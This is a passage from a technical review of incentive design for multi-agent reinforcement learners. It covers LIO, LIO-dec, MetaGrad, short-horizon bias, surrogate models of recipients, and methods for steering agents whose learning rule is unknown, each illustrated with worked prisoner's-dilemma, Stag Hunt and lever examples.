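Yang and colleagues explain that the designer learned to raise welfare through equality alone because taxes take time to affect productivity. Suppose that productivity is 100 and equality is 0.5, so welfare, their product, is 50. A new tax raises equality to 0.8 at once, but each policy update afterwards lowers productivity by 2%. After one update, welfare is 78.4, which is the only result that a designer with $M = 1$ measures. After 24 updates, welfare is below 50 and still falling.

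This explanation doesn't fully match MetaGrad's published gradient, which contains only the effect of taxes on the agents' updated policies. Redistribution raises equality directly, even if no agent changes its policy, and the formula has no term for that. Taxes could still have raised equality through learning if the highest earners were the first to cut back. In either case, the gradient includes only the work lost over one update. The reinforcement-learning planner also had a short period of high welfare, so the peak is not specific to MetaGrad.

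### Unrolling more updates

Yang and colleagues used $M = 1$ in all their experiments, so their results don't show whether a longer horizon would prevent the peak. Research on training neural networks suggests that short horizons cause a systematic error and that modest extensions may not fix it. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) found that methods that choose a learning rate by differentiating through training still picked rates several orders of magnitude too small with a horizon of 100 updates. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compares short horizons with differentiating through the entire run, which it shortened to 200 or 1,000 updates. The full horizon gave substantially better results on three small datasets but made little difference on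 Fashion-MNIST, a clothing-image dataset. These results concern learning rates rather than payments, so they only indicate the kind of error to expect.

In the tax example, a short horizon makes an incentive look too good. It can also make one look too expensive. When agents pay out of their own reward, Sun and colleagues' condition for lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is that the recipient's step size $a$ is at least 0.5. Suppose instead that the giver holds its payment fixed for $M$ updates and counts everything that happens in the $M$ episodes after them. One more unit of payment raises the recipient's probability of cooperating by $a$ after the first update, $2a$ after the second, and so on. Each unit of probability is worth 2 to the giver, so the total benefit is $aM(M+1)$. Near full cooperation, the extra payments cost about $M$. The payment is therefore worthwhile if

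$$a(M+1) \geq 1$$

With $M = 1$, this is Sun and colleagues' condition. With $a = 0.1$, which led to endless cycles under their rule, a horizon of nine updates would be enough. If the giver also counts the payments for the additional cooperation, at a payment of 1, it needs 19 updates. These horizons are rough estimates because the calculation ignores that a probability can't exceed 1.

More recent work does unroll many updates, in games with a simpler structure. Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, treat a large population of identical players as a continuous distribution, so that each player responds to the distribution and not to particular opponents. They show that the error from this simplification shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ players. The players' learning rule updates a score $\zeta$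 for each action:

$$\zeta \leftarrow (1-\lambda\tau)\,\zeta + \lambda\, q$$

Here $q$ is the action's long-run value, $\lambda$ is the learning rate, and $\tau$ is the weight on a bonus for keeping choices random. The designer applies this rule $T$ times and differentiates through all the steps. Corecco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting derivative approaches the one at the players' true equilibrium as $T$ grows.

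The formula also shows how much of a payment's effect a single update misses. If a payment changes $q$, and $q$ doesn't depend on the scores, the derivative after $T$ updates is a fraction $1-(1-\lambda\tau)^T$ of its final value. With $\lambda\tau = 0.01$, one update captures 1% of the payment's eventual effect, 100 updates capture 63%, and 300 capture 95%. If the designer pays the full cost from the first episode but sees only part of the benefit, the cost would therefore outweigh the benefit.

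Storing $T$ updates normally takes memory in proportion to $T$. Corecco and colleagues reorganized the computation so that memory grows with $\sqrt{T}$, and report using up to 80% less memory in practice. They used the method to set congestion prices in a standard test problem and to design auctions. The auctions raised more revenue than the usual first-price format, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

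Their players' values come from known equations, so the designer does not need to estimate a gradient from sampled play. In Escape Room or the simulated economy, each additional update would add sampling noise and second derivatives of a neural network, and the agents differ from one another. Whether a longer horizon would help MetaGrad in those games depends on whether that noise grows faster than the error from looking only one step ahead.

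## What must the giver know about the recipient, and can it be estimated?

LIO and MetaGrad both calculate how an incentive changes the recipient's next policy, so both need a copy of the recipient's learning rule. In nearly all of their experiments that copy was exact, because one program trained the giver and the recipients together. An agent that gives incentives to a learner with a different owner would have to estimate whatever that owner keeps private.

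### What each part of the gradient requires

For each recipient, LIO's gradient multiplies the effect of the incentives on the recipient's updated policy parameters by the effect of those parameters on the giver's return. To compute the first effect, the giver needs the recipient's learning rate $\beta$, observations, actions and policy parameters. It also has to assume that the recipient learns by policy gradient and counts every incentive in full as reward.

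The giver needs the recipient's updated parameters and a new episode played after the update to estimate how those parameters affect its own return. The updated parameters depend on every reward the recipient received, so the giver also needs the recipient's extrinsic rewards and any payments from other givers, although neither appears in the derivative of the update.

| What the giver assumes it has | Use in the calculation | Effect if wrong |
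|---|---|---|
| The recipient's policy parameters | Direction and result of the update | Misjudges how far an update will change each action's probability |
| The form of the update | The expression that the giver differentiates | Can raise a payment that it should lower, or the reverse |
| The learning rate | Size of a payment's effect | Changes the speed of learning, and misallocates payments among several recipients |
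| The recipient's observations | Inputs to the policy | Attributes an action to the wrong situation |
| The recipient's actions | Choice of payment, direction of the update | Pays for the wrong action |
| All the rewards the recipient received | The updated parameters | Evaluates the payment at a policy the recipient doesn't have |
| Payments that count in full and that the recipient can't refuse | Derivative of the recipient's return | Overestimates the effect, which is zero if the recipient refuses |
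| A new episode after the recipient's update | Value of the changed behavior to the giver | Measures behavior that the payment hasn't influenced yet |

Yang and colleagues did not test what happens when each of these assumptions fails. The last column and the calculations in the next two subsections are derived from their equations. The calculations use the memoryless prisoner's dilemma from earlier.

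### A misjudged learning rate

In that game, a recipient with step size $a$ changes its probability of cooperating, $p$, by $a(e_C - e_D - 1)$, where $e_C$ and $e_D$ are its payments for cooperating and defecting. If payments are free, a giver with step size $b$ raises $e_C$ by $2ab$ per iteration. If the giver assumes the recipient's step size is $a'$ instead of $a$, it raises $e_C$ by $2a'b$. The payment still moves in the right direction, and the giver could correct the error by changing its own step size, since the increase depends only on the product of the two step sizes.

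The speed can still affect the outcome. In the worked run with $a = 0.1$, $b = 1$ and no negative payments, cooperation fell from 0.5 to 0.20 before recovering. If the giver assumes $a = 0.05$ instead, its payment grows half as fast and cooperation reaches zero in iteration 8. Cooperation recovers even from there under the exact formula, but it would not if the recipient learned from experience.

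If the payments come out of the giver's own reward, the error also changes how much paying seems to be worth. The update for $e_C$ is then $b(2a - \hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the recipient's updated probability of cooperating. Suppose a giver plays separate games with a fast learner and a slow one, and assumes that both have a step size of 0.1:

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| True step size | 0.2 | 0.05 |
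| Probability of cooperating | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Correct change in payment, divided by $b$ | +0.10 | -0.05 |
| Change the giver makes, divided by $b$ | -0.10 | +0.05 |

The giver raises one payment and cuts the other when it should do the reverse. If payments cost it nothing, it would raise both equally, even though a unit paid to the fast learner produces four times as much extra cooperation.

Overestimating the recipient's step size can also help. When the true step size is 0.1 and incentives are deducted from the giver's own reward, givers that use the correct value end up in endless cycles. A giver that assumes 0.5 never lowers its incentive, because $2 \times 0.5 - \hat p$ can't be negative, and cooperation lasts. The overestimate does better here because the formula counts only one update's benefit, and the larger value makes up for the benefit of later updates.

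### A wrong form of update

An error in the form of the update can reverse the direction. Suppose the recipient doesn't maximize its reward but adjusts its cooperation until its average reward reaches a target of -1.5. If the giver always defects and pays only for cooperation, the recipient's average reward is $-2 + p(e_C - 1)$, and its update might be

$$\hat p = p + a\,\big[-1.5 + 2 - p\,(e_C - 1)\big]$$

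The derivative with respect to $e_C$ is $-ap$, but the giver's formula has $+a$. The recipient's probability of cooperating settles at $p = 0.5/(e_C - 1)$, which is one half for an incentive of 2 and one quarter for an incentive of 3. A LIO giver would keep raising the incentive to its maximum, which would lower its own extrinsic return from -1 to -1.5 per round.

The giver doesn't discover the mistake by waiting for a new episode. It correctly learns from that episode that each cooperative move is worth 2, but it calculates the payment's effect on the recipient's policy and never compares that calculation with what the recipient did next.

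Ordinary learners' updates can also differ from the formula, for instance if they use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each step. In an extreme case, the recipient moves $p$ by a fixed amount, up if $e_C - e_D$ exceeds 1 and down if it doesn't. Raising a payment from 0.5 to 0.6 then has no effect, although the giver's formula predicts the same benefit as for any other increase of 0.1. If payments are free, the giver still raises the difference past 1 and the recipient learns to cooperate. If the giver bears their cost, it also pays for increases that don't affect what the recipient learns.

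A recipient may also value payments less than extrinsic reward. If it values each unit of payment as $w$ units of extrinsic reward, it becomes more cooperative only if $e_C - e_D$ exceeds $1/w$. At $w = 0.5$ the threshold is 2. At $w = 1/3$ it is 3, which is LIO's maximum payment, so no allowed payment would work.

### LIO with a fitted model of the recipient

Researchers on opponent shaping had already faced the problem of hidden parameters. Foerster and colleagues replaced the other agent's parameters in LOLA with estimates fitted to its observed behavior, and kept refitting them to the most recent data because the other agent was still learning. Yang and colleagues adopted the idea in a version of LIO that they call fully decentralized, or LIO-dec. At the end of each episode, the giver finds the parameters $\vartheta$ that make the recipient's observed actions most probable, a procedure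 known as maximum likelihood:

$$\tilde\theta^j = \arg\max_{\vartheta}\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi_{\vartheta}(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)$$

The giver uses the fitted policy as a surrogate model of the recipient. It simulates the recipient's update by applying the policy gradient formula to this model, using the rewards and payments from the episode. It then differentiates through the simulated update exactly as LIO differentiates through the real one. The recipient makes its own update, which the giver doesn't see.

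LIO-dec solved both small Escape Room games, ER(2,1) and ER(3,2), but learned more slowly than LIO with direct access. The paper reports no LIO-dec run on Cleanup, which would be much harder because the giver would have to fit a network that takes images as input. The recipients there are also actor-critic learners, so the giver would need to model each recipient's critic too in order to reproduce its update.

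Even in LIO-dec, the giver must observe or estimate the recipient's observations, actions and individual rewards, and it must know that the recipient learns by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that any environment where incentives are feasible meets these requirements, because a giver needs the same observations to choose incentives rationally. This argument is convincing for actions, since a giver can't reward a lever-pull that it can't detect, but less so for the recipient's individual rewards. In the memoryless prisoner's dilemma, the update for $e_C$ doesn't contain the recipient's payoffs, so a giver could learn to reward cooperation without observing them.

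Escape Room also makes these requirements easy to meet. Every agent sees all positions, and the rules determine each agent's extrinsic reward from the moves. In the original five-player Cleanup, each agent sees only part of the map, so a giver would have to work out what the recipient could see when it acted.

### Why matching behavior is not enough

Even a perfect fit to the recipient's behavior doesn't determine how the recipient will learn. Suppose the recipient pulls the lever with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-k\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its parameter and $k$ is a fixed scale inside its network. Two recipients with different $k$ can both pull 10% of the time. But the same reward moves $\theta$ in proportion to $k$, and each unit of $\theta$ moves the probability in proportion to $k$, so learning speed grows as $k^2$. With the same learning rate $\beta$, a recipient with $k = 2$ learns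 four times as fast as one with $k = 1$, so a giver that knew $\beta$ exactly could still misjudge the recipient's speed.

Exploration can cause a larger error. LIO's recipients choose at random part of the time, and the giver observes only the resulting actions. In two-player Escape Room this share starts at 0.5. A recipient whose learned policy pulls the lever 1% of the time then pulls it about 17% of the time in practice:

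$$0.5 \times 0.01 + \frac{0.5}{3} \approx 0.17$$

The sensitivity of an action's probability $p$ to its own parameter is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 for the learned policy and 0.14 for the observed behavior. A giver that leaves random exploration out of its model would overestimate this sensitivity about 14-fold.

Fitting also needs data. A recipient that pulls the lever with probability 0.1 at each step never pulls it in about 59% of five-step episodes, and the maximum-likelihood estimate from such an episode is a pull probability of zero. Pooling 20 episodes gives 100 steps and reduces the standard error to 0.03, but the recipient updates its policy 20 times while the data is collected. The recipients in Escape Room used a learning rate of only 0.0001, which makes older data less misleading.

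An inaccurate model can also reverse the estimated value of cooperation. Take a giver that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, and so gets -1 if the recipient cooperates and -3 if it defects. The recipient really cooperates with probability 0.9 after its update, but the giver's model has 0.7. Using the model's directions on the real actions, the average estimate of the slope is

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-0.7) \times (-3) = -0.06$$

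The true slope is +0.18, but the giver would conclude that more cooperation is bad for it and lower the payment. If it first subtracts its average return of -1.2 from each outcome, the estimate becomes +0.18, which is exactly right even though the model is wrong. LIO's published loss does not include this baseline. In the one-step lever example, where the giver gets 10 or 0, the estimated slope stays positive whatever the model's error, so a poor model may do less harm in Escape Room than in other games.

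### The untested claim about MetaGrad

In the MetaGrad paper, Yang and colleagues say that their designer could use behavioral cloning (fitting a model to imitate observed actions) instead of the agents' policy parameters and gradients. They cite LOLA and LIO in support. The paper and its appendices include no MetaGrad run with cloned models, so the evidence comes from experiments with other methods, including LIO-dec in two small games.

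Cloning would be hardest to rely on in Gather-Trade-Build, the simulated economy. The designer's network doesn't receive the agents' private skills or utility functions, but the calculation from tax rates to reward that trains the network includes the utility function. An agent with $z$ coins values one more coin at about $z^{-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is a positive constant that sets how quickly extra coins lose value. If $\rho$ were 0.5, another coin would be worth 0.5 to an agent with 4 coins and 0.1 to an agent with 100. A designer that cloned only the agents' actions wouldn't have $\rho$, and could misjudge how strongly a tax discourages each agent.

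In the runs that started from pre-trained agents, the researchers also left a memory layer out of the agents' policy network to avoid complications with second-order gradients, although the designer's network and the value networks had one. In both Cleanup and the economy, all agents shared one set of policy parameters. A real designer couldn't make these choices for separately owned learners.

### The objection on access and scale

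Gemp and colleagues object that a LIO agent needs every other agent's action policy, incentive function and return, which makes the method "difficult to scale and decentralize". They left LIO out of their own Cleanup test for this reason. The agent needs the incentive functions because a recipient's update depends on the incentives it receives from everyone.

LIO with direct access requires much more communication than D3C, Gemp and colleagues' own method. In five-player Escape Room, a LIO giver needs the current parameters of four other policies after every update. The weights between the two hidden layers of those policies alone amount to 8,192 numbers. In D3C, agents share their rewards and the weights they use to divide those rewards. Over a five-step episode, an agent would receive 20 rewards from the other four.

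Gemp and colleagues had the same difficulty with D3C, whose exact gradient requires each agent to differentiate through all the others' loss functions. They used this gradient only in a traffic game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the gradient with random trials of different reward shares, which need no model of the other agents but give a noisier signal.

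The LIO paper already contained a partial answer. Yang and colleagues note that the computation grows only linearly with the number of recipients, and LIO reached the optimum in the five-player game. They define decentralization as each agent having its own parameters and pursuing its own reward, with nobody optimizing the group's total. LIO meets that definition even when agents can read each other's parameters. But Gemp and colleagues object to what agents must share, and only LIO-dec answers that objection.

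LIO-dec removes the need to share policy parameters, but agents must still observe rewards, and each agent must fit a model of every agent it can give incentives to. If everyone can give incentives to everyone else, a group of five must fit 20 models after each episode, and a group of ten must fit 90. The largest reported test of LIO-dec had three agents.

### Recipients with a reason to hide

The other agents' owners may also refuse to share information. Baumann and colleagues study a central planner that anticipates the players' next update. They call access to the players' policy parameters and gradients a "restrictive assumption" and note that agents may have an incentive to conceal how they work. They suggest using the same maximum likelihood estimate instead.

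An estimate based on behavior can be wrong if the recipient has a reason to mislead the giver. For example, the earlier giver that pays out of its own reward and assumes a step size of 0.1 raises the payment for cooperating whenever the recipient cooperates less than 20% of the time. If the recipient holds its cooperation at 10%, the payment rises by 0.1 per iteration, with $b = 1$, until it reaches the maximum of 3 after 30 iterations. The recipient then gets 0.2 more per round than it would by always defecting. The giver gains 0.2 from the cooperation and pays 0.3 for it, so it would have done better to pay nothing.

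An ordinary policy gradient learner wouldn't do this, because it would cooperate more as soon as the payment exceeded 1. In both cases the giver's model describes the recipient's current policy well, and is wrong only about how the recipient responds to payments.

### Surrogate models in later work

Later work has developed surrogate models for shaping through actions and for reputation, but not for learned payments. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* models the other agent's policy with a classifier that predicts its next action. The agent keeps this model between iterations and updates it on newly observed actions, so it doesn't have to fit a new model from a single episode. It then uses the model in simulated episodes, which provide as much practice data as the agent wants but require a simulator of the environment. LIO-dec doesn't need a simulator because the recipient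 itself plays the new episode.

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, each agent freezes its fitted models of its co-players, replays recorded encounters through them, and takes several learning steps before it collects new data. The agent therefore computes those steps as if its co-players' behavior were fixed. A LIO recipient changes its policy after every episode, and the giver needs to predict both the current policy and that change.

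*Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) models the opponent's learning step itself. It studies one-round games in which each payoff has several components, and an agent doesn't know how its opponent weighs them. Without knowing this utility function, the agent couldn't calculate the direction of the opponent's next step even if it knew the learning algorithm. The paper's method, LOLAM, therefore estimates the step from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that predicts new values from similar past cases. LOLAM makes no assumption about the opponent's algorithm, which the paper argues is an advantage if the opponent learns differently from the agent.

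Applied to payments, this approach could detect the recipient with a reward target, because that recipient would cooperate noticeably less after each raise. But the giver would have to vary its payments enough to see their effect, and a policy network has thousands of parameters, while a player in a one-round game needs only a few. The giver could instead predict how the probabilities of a few important actions change. This would be a much smaller problem, but the prediction would not supply the full parameter update that LIO differentiates.

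## What can a giver do when the recipient's learning rule is unknown?

A giver that doesn't know how a recipient learns can't differentiate through the recipient's update, but it can still change the rewards it gives and observe what the recipient does next. Several methods do this, relying on repeated learning runs, a list of candidate learning rules, a property that many learners share, or an agreement among the agents about how to exchange rewards.

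### Learning on a slower clock

The most direct approach is a two-timescale giver, where each of the giver's episodes spans many of the recipient's episodes and updates. Yang and colleagues built one in 2020 that solved the fixed-role Escape Room, but it learned slowly and needed a recipient that learned fast.

In the lever example, suppose A2 starts with a probability of 0.1 of pulling the lever, learns at a rate of 0.25 and receives an incentive of 2 for every pull. On average, it needs about 106 episodes to reach a probability of 0.9. Those episodes give A1 only one result, how well an incentive of 2 worked. Comparing five incentive levels with ten runs each would take more than 5,000 episodes. Short runs also favor high incentives. With an incentive of 1.1, A2 gains only 0.1 from each pull, so after 106 episodes it would still pull only about 13% of the time, although 1.1 is enough to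 teach it to pull eventually.

In 2022, Lu, Willi and colleagues developed the same idea for influence through actions, called model-free opponent shaping. They treat each episode of the original game as one step of a larger game. The state of this larger game is the agents' current policies, and the shaping agent's move is the policy it will play in the next episode. One episode of the larger game covers a whole learning run of the co-player, after which the co-player starts again from scratch. A standard learning algorithm trains the shaping agent on its reward from the entire run, so the agent needs no derivative of the co-player's update and can plan many updates ahead. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to extort ordinary learners, getting them to cooperate while keeping most of the benefit. The shaping agent could instead choose a payment schedule as its move.

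Both methods need many learning runs from similar starting points. A recipient's owner is unlikely to keep resetting it so that a giver can practice. Without resets, a giver that tests a payment of 2 first will test the next amount on an A2 that already pulls the lever. The giver could practice on simulated recipients, but it would have to know which learning rule to simulate.

### Steering with a list of candidate rules

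*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies how to steer agents whose learning rule is unknown. Steering means paying learning agents over time so that they reach a chosen joint policy. A central designer gets one run with the real agents and can't reset them. Before that run, it can simulate every learning rule on a finite list as often as it likes, and the true rule must be on the list.

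The rules can differ in any way as long as the agents are Markovian. An agent is Markovian if its next policy depends only on its current policy and the current rewards:

$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid \pi_t,\, r + u_t)$$

Here $r$ stands for the agents' own rewards, $u_t$ for the designer's payments at update $t$, and $f$ for the learning rule, which may be random. Payments can't be negative or exceed a cap $U_{\max}$. LIO's policy gradient recipients fit this definition. The recipient with a reward target, which cooperates less when it gets more, also fits because its update uses only its current behavior and payments. A recipient that trains with Adam doesn't fit, because Adam carries averages of past gradients from one update to the next.

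The designer looks for a strategy $\psi$ that sets each payment from the whole history of the run, since the agents' responses to earlier payments are its only evidence about their learning rule. The strategy maximizes an average over the list $\mathcal F$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E_{\psi,f}\Big[\omega\,\eta(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\pi_t,u_t)\Big]$$

The function $\eta$ scores the agents' policy after the last update, $C$ is the expected total payment to the agents, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the score relative to the payment. Huang and colleagues define the steering gap as the difference between the best possible score and the final policy's score.

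Huang and colleagues prove that the best strategy under this objective is Pareto optimal, meaning that any other strategy with a lower cost or a smaller gap under one learning rule must do worse on one of the two measures under some rule on the list. The gap is also small under every rule if a good enough strategy exists and the weight $\omega$ is at least $U_{\max}NHT|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon$, where $N$ is the number of agents, $H$ the number of steps in the game and $\varepsilon$ the extra gap that the designer tolerates. With a weight this large, an extra gap of $\varepsilon$ under a single rule outweighs any possible saving in payments. This bound is very conservative. With two agents, a one-step game, 500 updates, a cap of 1, one known rule and a tolerance of 0.01, it would be 100,000. In their tests with known rules, the smallest weights they found that kept the gap within 0.01 were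 70 and 20.

### When steering can succeed

A suitable strategy exists for agents that learn by natural policy gradient, if the designer knows the rule, the run is long enough and the payment cap is high enough. These agents multiply the probability of each action by $\exp(\alpha A)$ and rescale, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the agent's average. The designer chooses payments that make each advantage proportional to $\log(\pi^*/\pi_t)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target probability and $\pi_t$ the current one. The distance to the target then shrinks by a constant fraction at every update. For example, if the target is to cooperate 90% of the time and each update closes a tenth of the distance, measured in log-odds, a player that starts at 10% would reach 84% after 20 updates.

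The proof covers noisy and even biased agents, as long as their estimates of the advantages agree well enough with the true ones on average. The recipient with a reward target doesn't meet this condition, because it cooperates less when it is paid more for cooperating. Even if its rule is on the designer's list, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer can steer it.

If the designer doesn't know the learning rule, it can first use some updates to identify it from a list of candidates. Suppose that, whatever the agents' current policy, some payment makes any two rules on the list produce clearly different responses. The number of updates the designer needs then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. By this bound, identifying one rule out of 59,049 with 95% certainty takes less than four times as many updates as choosing between two.

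Huang and colleagues use different algorithms for short and long lists of candidate rules. For a short list, the designer keeps a running probability for each rule and bases its payments on those probabilities and the agents' current policies. For a long list this takes too much computation, so the designer uses the first part of the run to make the payments that best distinguish the rules, then treats the most likely rule as the true one for the rest of the run.

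### What the steering experiments show

The test for short lists was a Stag Hunt with natural policy gradient learners. Hunting together gives each player 5 and gathering together gives 2. A player that gathers while the other hunts gets 4, and the lone hunter gets 0. The agents' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, and the designer had 500 updates. The table shows how often the final policy came within 0.01 of the best score, with the total payment in brackets, averaged over 25 starting points:

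| Designer's strategy | True learning rate 0.7 | True learning rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.7 | 99% (10.6) | 100% (8.2) |
| Assumes 1.0 | 13% (7.6) | 100% (5.6) |
| Infers the rate during the run | 87% (10.5) | 99% (6.1) |

A designer that wrongly assumed the agents learned fast nearly always failed, and one that wrongly assumed they learned slowly paid 46% too much. Inferring the learning rate avoided most of the failures and overpayment, but the designer still failed a noticeable number of times with slow learners.

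The payments total 10.6 over 500 updates, or about 0.02 per update, in a game where the two players together get 10 by hunting. Such small payments are enough in the Stag Hunt because a player does better by hunting whenever the other hunts more than two-thirds of the time. Past that point, the players learn to hunt without payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer would have to keep paying, because cooperation collapses without payments, as it did in Baumann and colleagues' experiment. The objective also scores only the policy after the last update, so it gives the designer no reason to make cooperation last.

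The test for long lists had ten players with two actions each, and the designer succeeded only if all ten chose one particular action. The players had no rewards of their own. Some were "avaricious" and learned more slowly once their payments passed a threshold, which was 0.25 or 0.75, while the rest learned at a steady rate. With three possible types for each player, the list had $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules. Payments below a player's threshold don't reveal its type, so the designer had to pay generously for a short time to find out. By planning its exploration, the designer identified the types almost perfectly after 30 updates, while random payments took more than 300. The resulting gap and cost were close to those of a designer that knew the types from the start.

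This designer observed a sample of every agent's learning rate at each update, which an outsider would rarely see. A third test gave the designer more realistic access. Two agents with image-based neural networks, trained by PPO, played a Stag Hunt on a grid, and the designer saw only their recent behavior, not their policies. It steered them from hunting hares to hunting the stag, but it had trained its strategy with the agents' learning rule known.

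### Assuming only that the agents have little regret

The designer doesn't need a list of rules if it can rely on a property that all reasonable learners share. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game continues. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) requires a stronger property called no adaptive regret, which means that regret stays small over every stretch of rounds and not only over the whole run. Online gradient descent, a simple standard algorithm, has this property.

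This approach has been applied to mean-field games, which describe very large populations in which each agent's reward depends on the distribution of everyone's behavior. The incentive designer doesn't know the game's transition probabilities or the agents' own rewards. After each round, it sees the population's distribution over situations and actions, together with the path and noisy rewards of one randomly chosen agent.

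A small example shows how regret replaces the learning rule. Suppose agents choose between a lever and staying put, neither choice has any reward of its own, and the designer wants 80% of them at the lever. It pays for each action the target share minus the current share, plus a constant that keeps payments from being negative. If 30% are at the lever, it pays

$$0.8 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 \text{ for the lever}, \qquad 0.2 - 0.7 + 0.5 = 0 \text{ for staying}$$

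The population earns 0.3 per agent on average. At the target shares it would have earned 0.8 under the same payments, so its regret for the round is 0.5. This equals the squared distance from the target, $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$, and regret equals the squared distance for any other distribution too. If the population stayed away from the target, its regret would therefore keep growing, which contradicts the assumption. The payments shrink as the agents approach the target, and with 70% at the lever the designer pays 0.2 for pulling.

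If the designer doesn't know how the game's states change, it can't tell which distributions are possible, so it steers the agents towards a policy instead. It picks the policy that would be best under the most favorable transition probabilities that fit its data. If that policy isn't good, the agents' attempt to follow it produces data that corrects the designer's estimate. The designer changes the target only when the number of times some action has been taken in some situation has doubled since the last change. Each change starts a new stretch of rounds, so regret has to stay small over every stretch.

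The total gap and, if the agents have no rewards of their own, the total payment are guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For agents that learn by online gradient descent, the bound on the total gap grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The bound on the average gap therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Widmer and colleagues report no experiments, so it isn't known how much faster real learners would converge than the bound implies.

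Payments don't vanish if the agents have rewards of their own. Widmer and colleagues compare the cost of these payments with a baseline that tops up every action to the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$, which makes the agents indifferent between actions. If staying put is worth 1 more than pulling the lever and nothing is worth more than staying, the baseline pays 1 for every pull, which is exactly what the lever-puller gives up. But if $r_{\max}$ comes from a door worth 10 more than staying, the baseline pays 11 for every pull, though the lever-puller still gives up only 1 by not staying. They prove only that the designer's average payment approaches this baseline or falls below it, and they acknowledge that cheaper baselines may exist.

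### Inferring what the recipient wants from its choices

A giver can also estimate what the recipient prefers and ignore how it learns. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies one recipient that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions with unknown average rewards. In each round, the giver offers a payment for every action. The giver then sees the recipient's choice and its own reward, but not the recipient's reward.

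Choices reveal only differences between rewards, because adding the same number to all of them changes no choice. Dogan and colleagues therefore set the first action's reward to zero and look for the values of the others that best explain the recipient's choices. For a round in which the recipient chose action $v$ under payments $\pi$, the misfit of a candidate list of values $s$ is

$$\max_a\,(s_a + \pi_a) - (s_v + \pi_v)$$

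This is how much the recipient would have given up by choosing $v$ if $s$ were correct. The estimate is the list with the smallest total misfit over all rounds.

Suppose the recipient values staying at 0 and pulling the lever at -1, and the giver has to estimate the value of pulling. The recipient stays when the giver offers 0.5 for pulling and pulls when the offer is 1.2. Any value between -1.2 and -0.5 fits both choices, and further offers would narrow the range around -1. If the recipient, still learning, mistakenly stays at an offer of 1.5, no value fits all three choices. The giver's estimate can then be too low until later rounds outweigh the mistake.

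For this to work, the recipient's mistakes have to become rarer. Dogan and colleagues assume that, after an initial period, the recipient's chance of a wrong choice in round $t$ is at most $k\sqrt{\log(2t)/t}$, where $k$ is a constant. With $k = 1$, the limit is 23% in round 100 and 3% in round 10,000. They show that a simple learner meets this condition if it usually picks the option it estimates to be best and sometimes explores. The assumption doesn't require knowing which learning algorithm the recipient uses.

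The giver makes some offers at random to learn about the recipient and otherwise makes the offers that look best under its current estimate. Its total loss, relative to a giver that knew all the average rewards, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The loss includes the payments, and the giver's score deducts the offers for all actions, not only the chosen one. Simulations of contracts between a utility and an energy storage operator agreed with the theory.

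The recipient in this model doesn't try to work out what the giver is learning. A recipient that cooperates just often enough to keep payments high, as in the earlier example of deception, would keep making choices that look wrong, which would violate the assumption about mistakes.

### If recipients best-respond at once

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) assumes much more about the recipients and in return estimates their preferences precisely. Each recipient picks a number $x$ from an interval, and its total cost is a private cost plus $p\,x$, where the planner sets the rate $p$. A negative rate is a subsidy. The recipient immediately responds with the $x$ that minimizes its total cost. Its private cost is a polynomial of known degree with unknown coefficients, and doesn't depend on what the other recipients do.

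One recipient in their simulation has the private cost $x + 0.5x^2$ on the interval from -1 to 1, and the planner wants $x = 0.5$. Without a subsidy, the recipient chooses -1. At $x = 0.5$, the marginal cost is 1.5, so a subsidy of 1.5 per unit leads the recipient to choose 0.5. A planner that knew the cost coefficients could calculate this rate directly. Otherwise, it estimates them by least squares from earlier subsidy rates and the recipient's responses.

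Most of the time, the planner bases the rates on its current estimate. When it has too little information for the number of rounds played, it sets random rates and updates the estimate. The number of random rounds grows roughly as $t^{2/3}$, and so does the total squared distance of the responses from the target, apart from a logarithmic factor. The average distance therefore tends to zero. Over 100 simulated runs with three recipients, the errors fell at about the predicted rates. Vasileiou and colleagues found that if the random rates varied too little, the average distance barely fell within the simulated period. Their measure of regret doesn't include the planner's payments.

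The assumption about costs is restrictive. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, a player's best response jumps from never cooperating to always cooperating when the payment passes 1. The planner learns only from responses inside the interval, so it would learn nothing from this recipient. Dogan and colleagues' estimator can use such all-or-nothing choices.

### A fixed exchange rule

DRIVE (Altmann et al., 2026) doesn't require an estimate of how other agents learn, because no agent learns an incentive function. All agents follow the same exchange rule and train on the resulting rewards.

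In the exchange described earlier, an agent that does at least as well as its critic expected sends its reward to its neighbors as a request, and each neighbor replies with the difference from its own average over the current training epoch. With several neighbors, an agent adds only the lowest reply it gets to its own reward and subtracts only the lowest reply it has sent, so the worst-off neighbor determines the penalty and a larger group doesn't dilute it.

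With two agents, the rule gives each one the following reward for learning:

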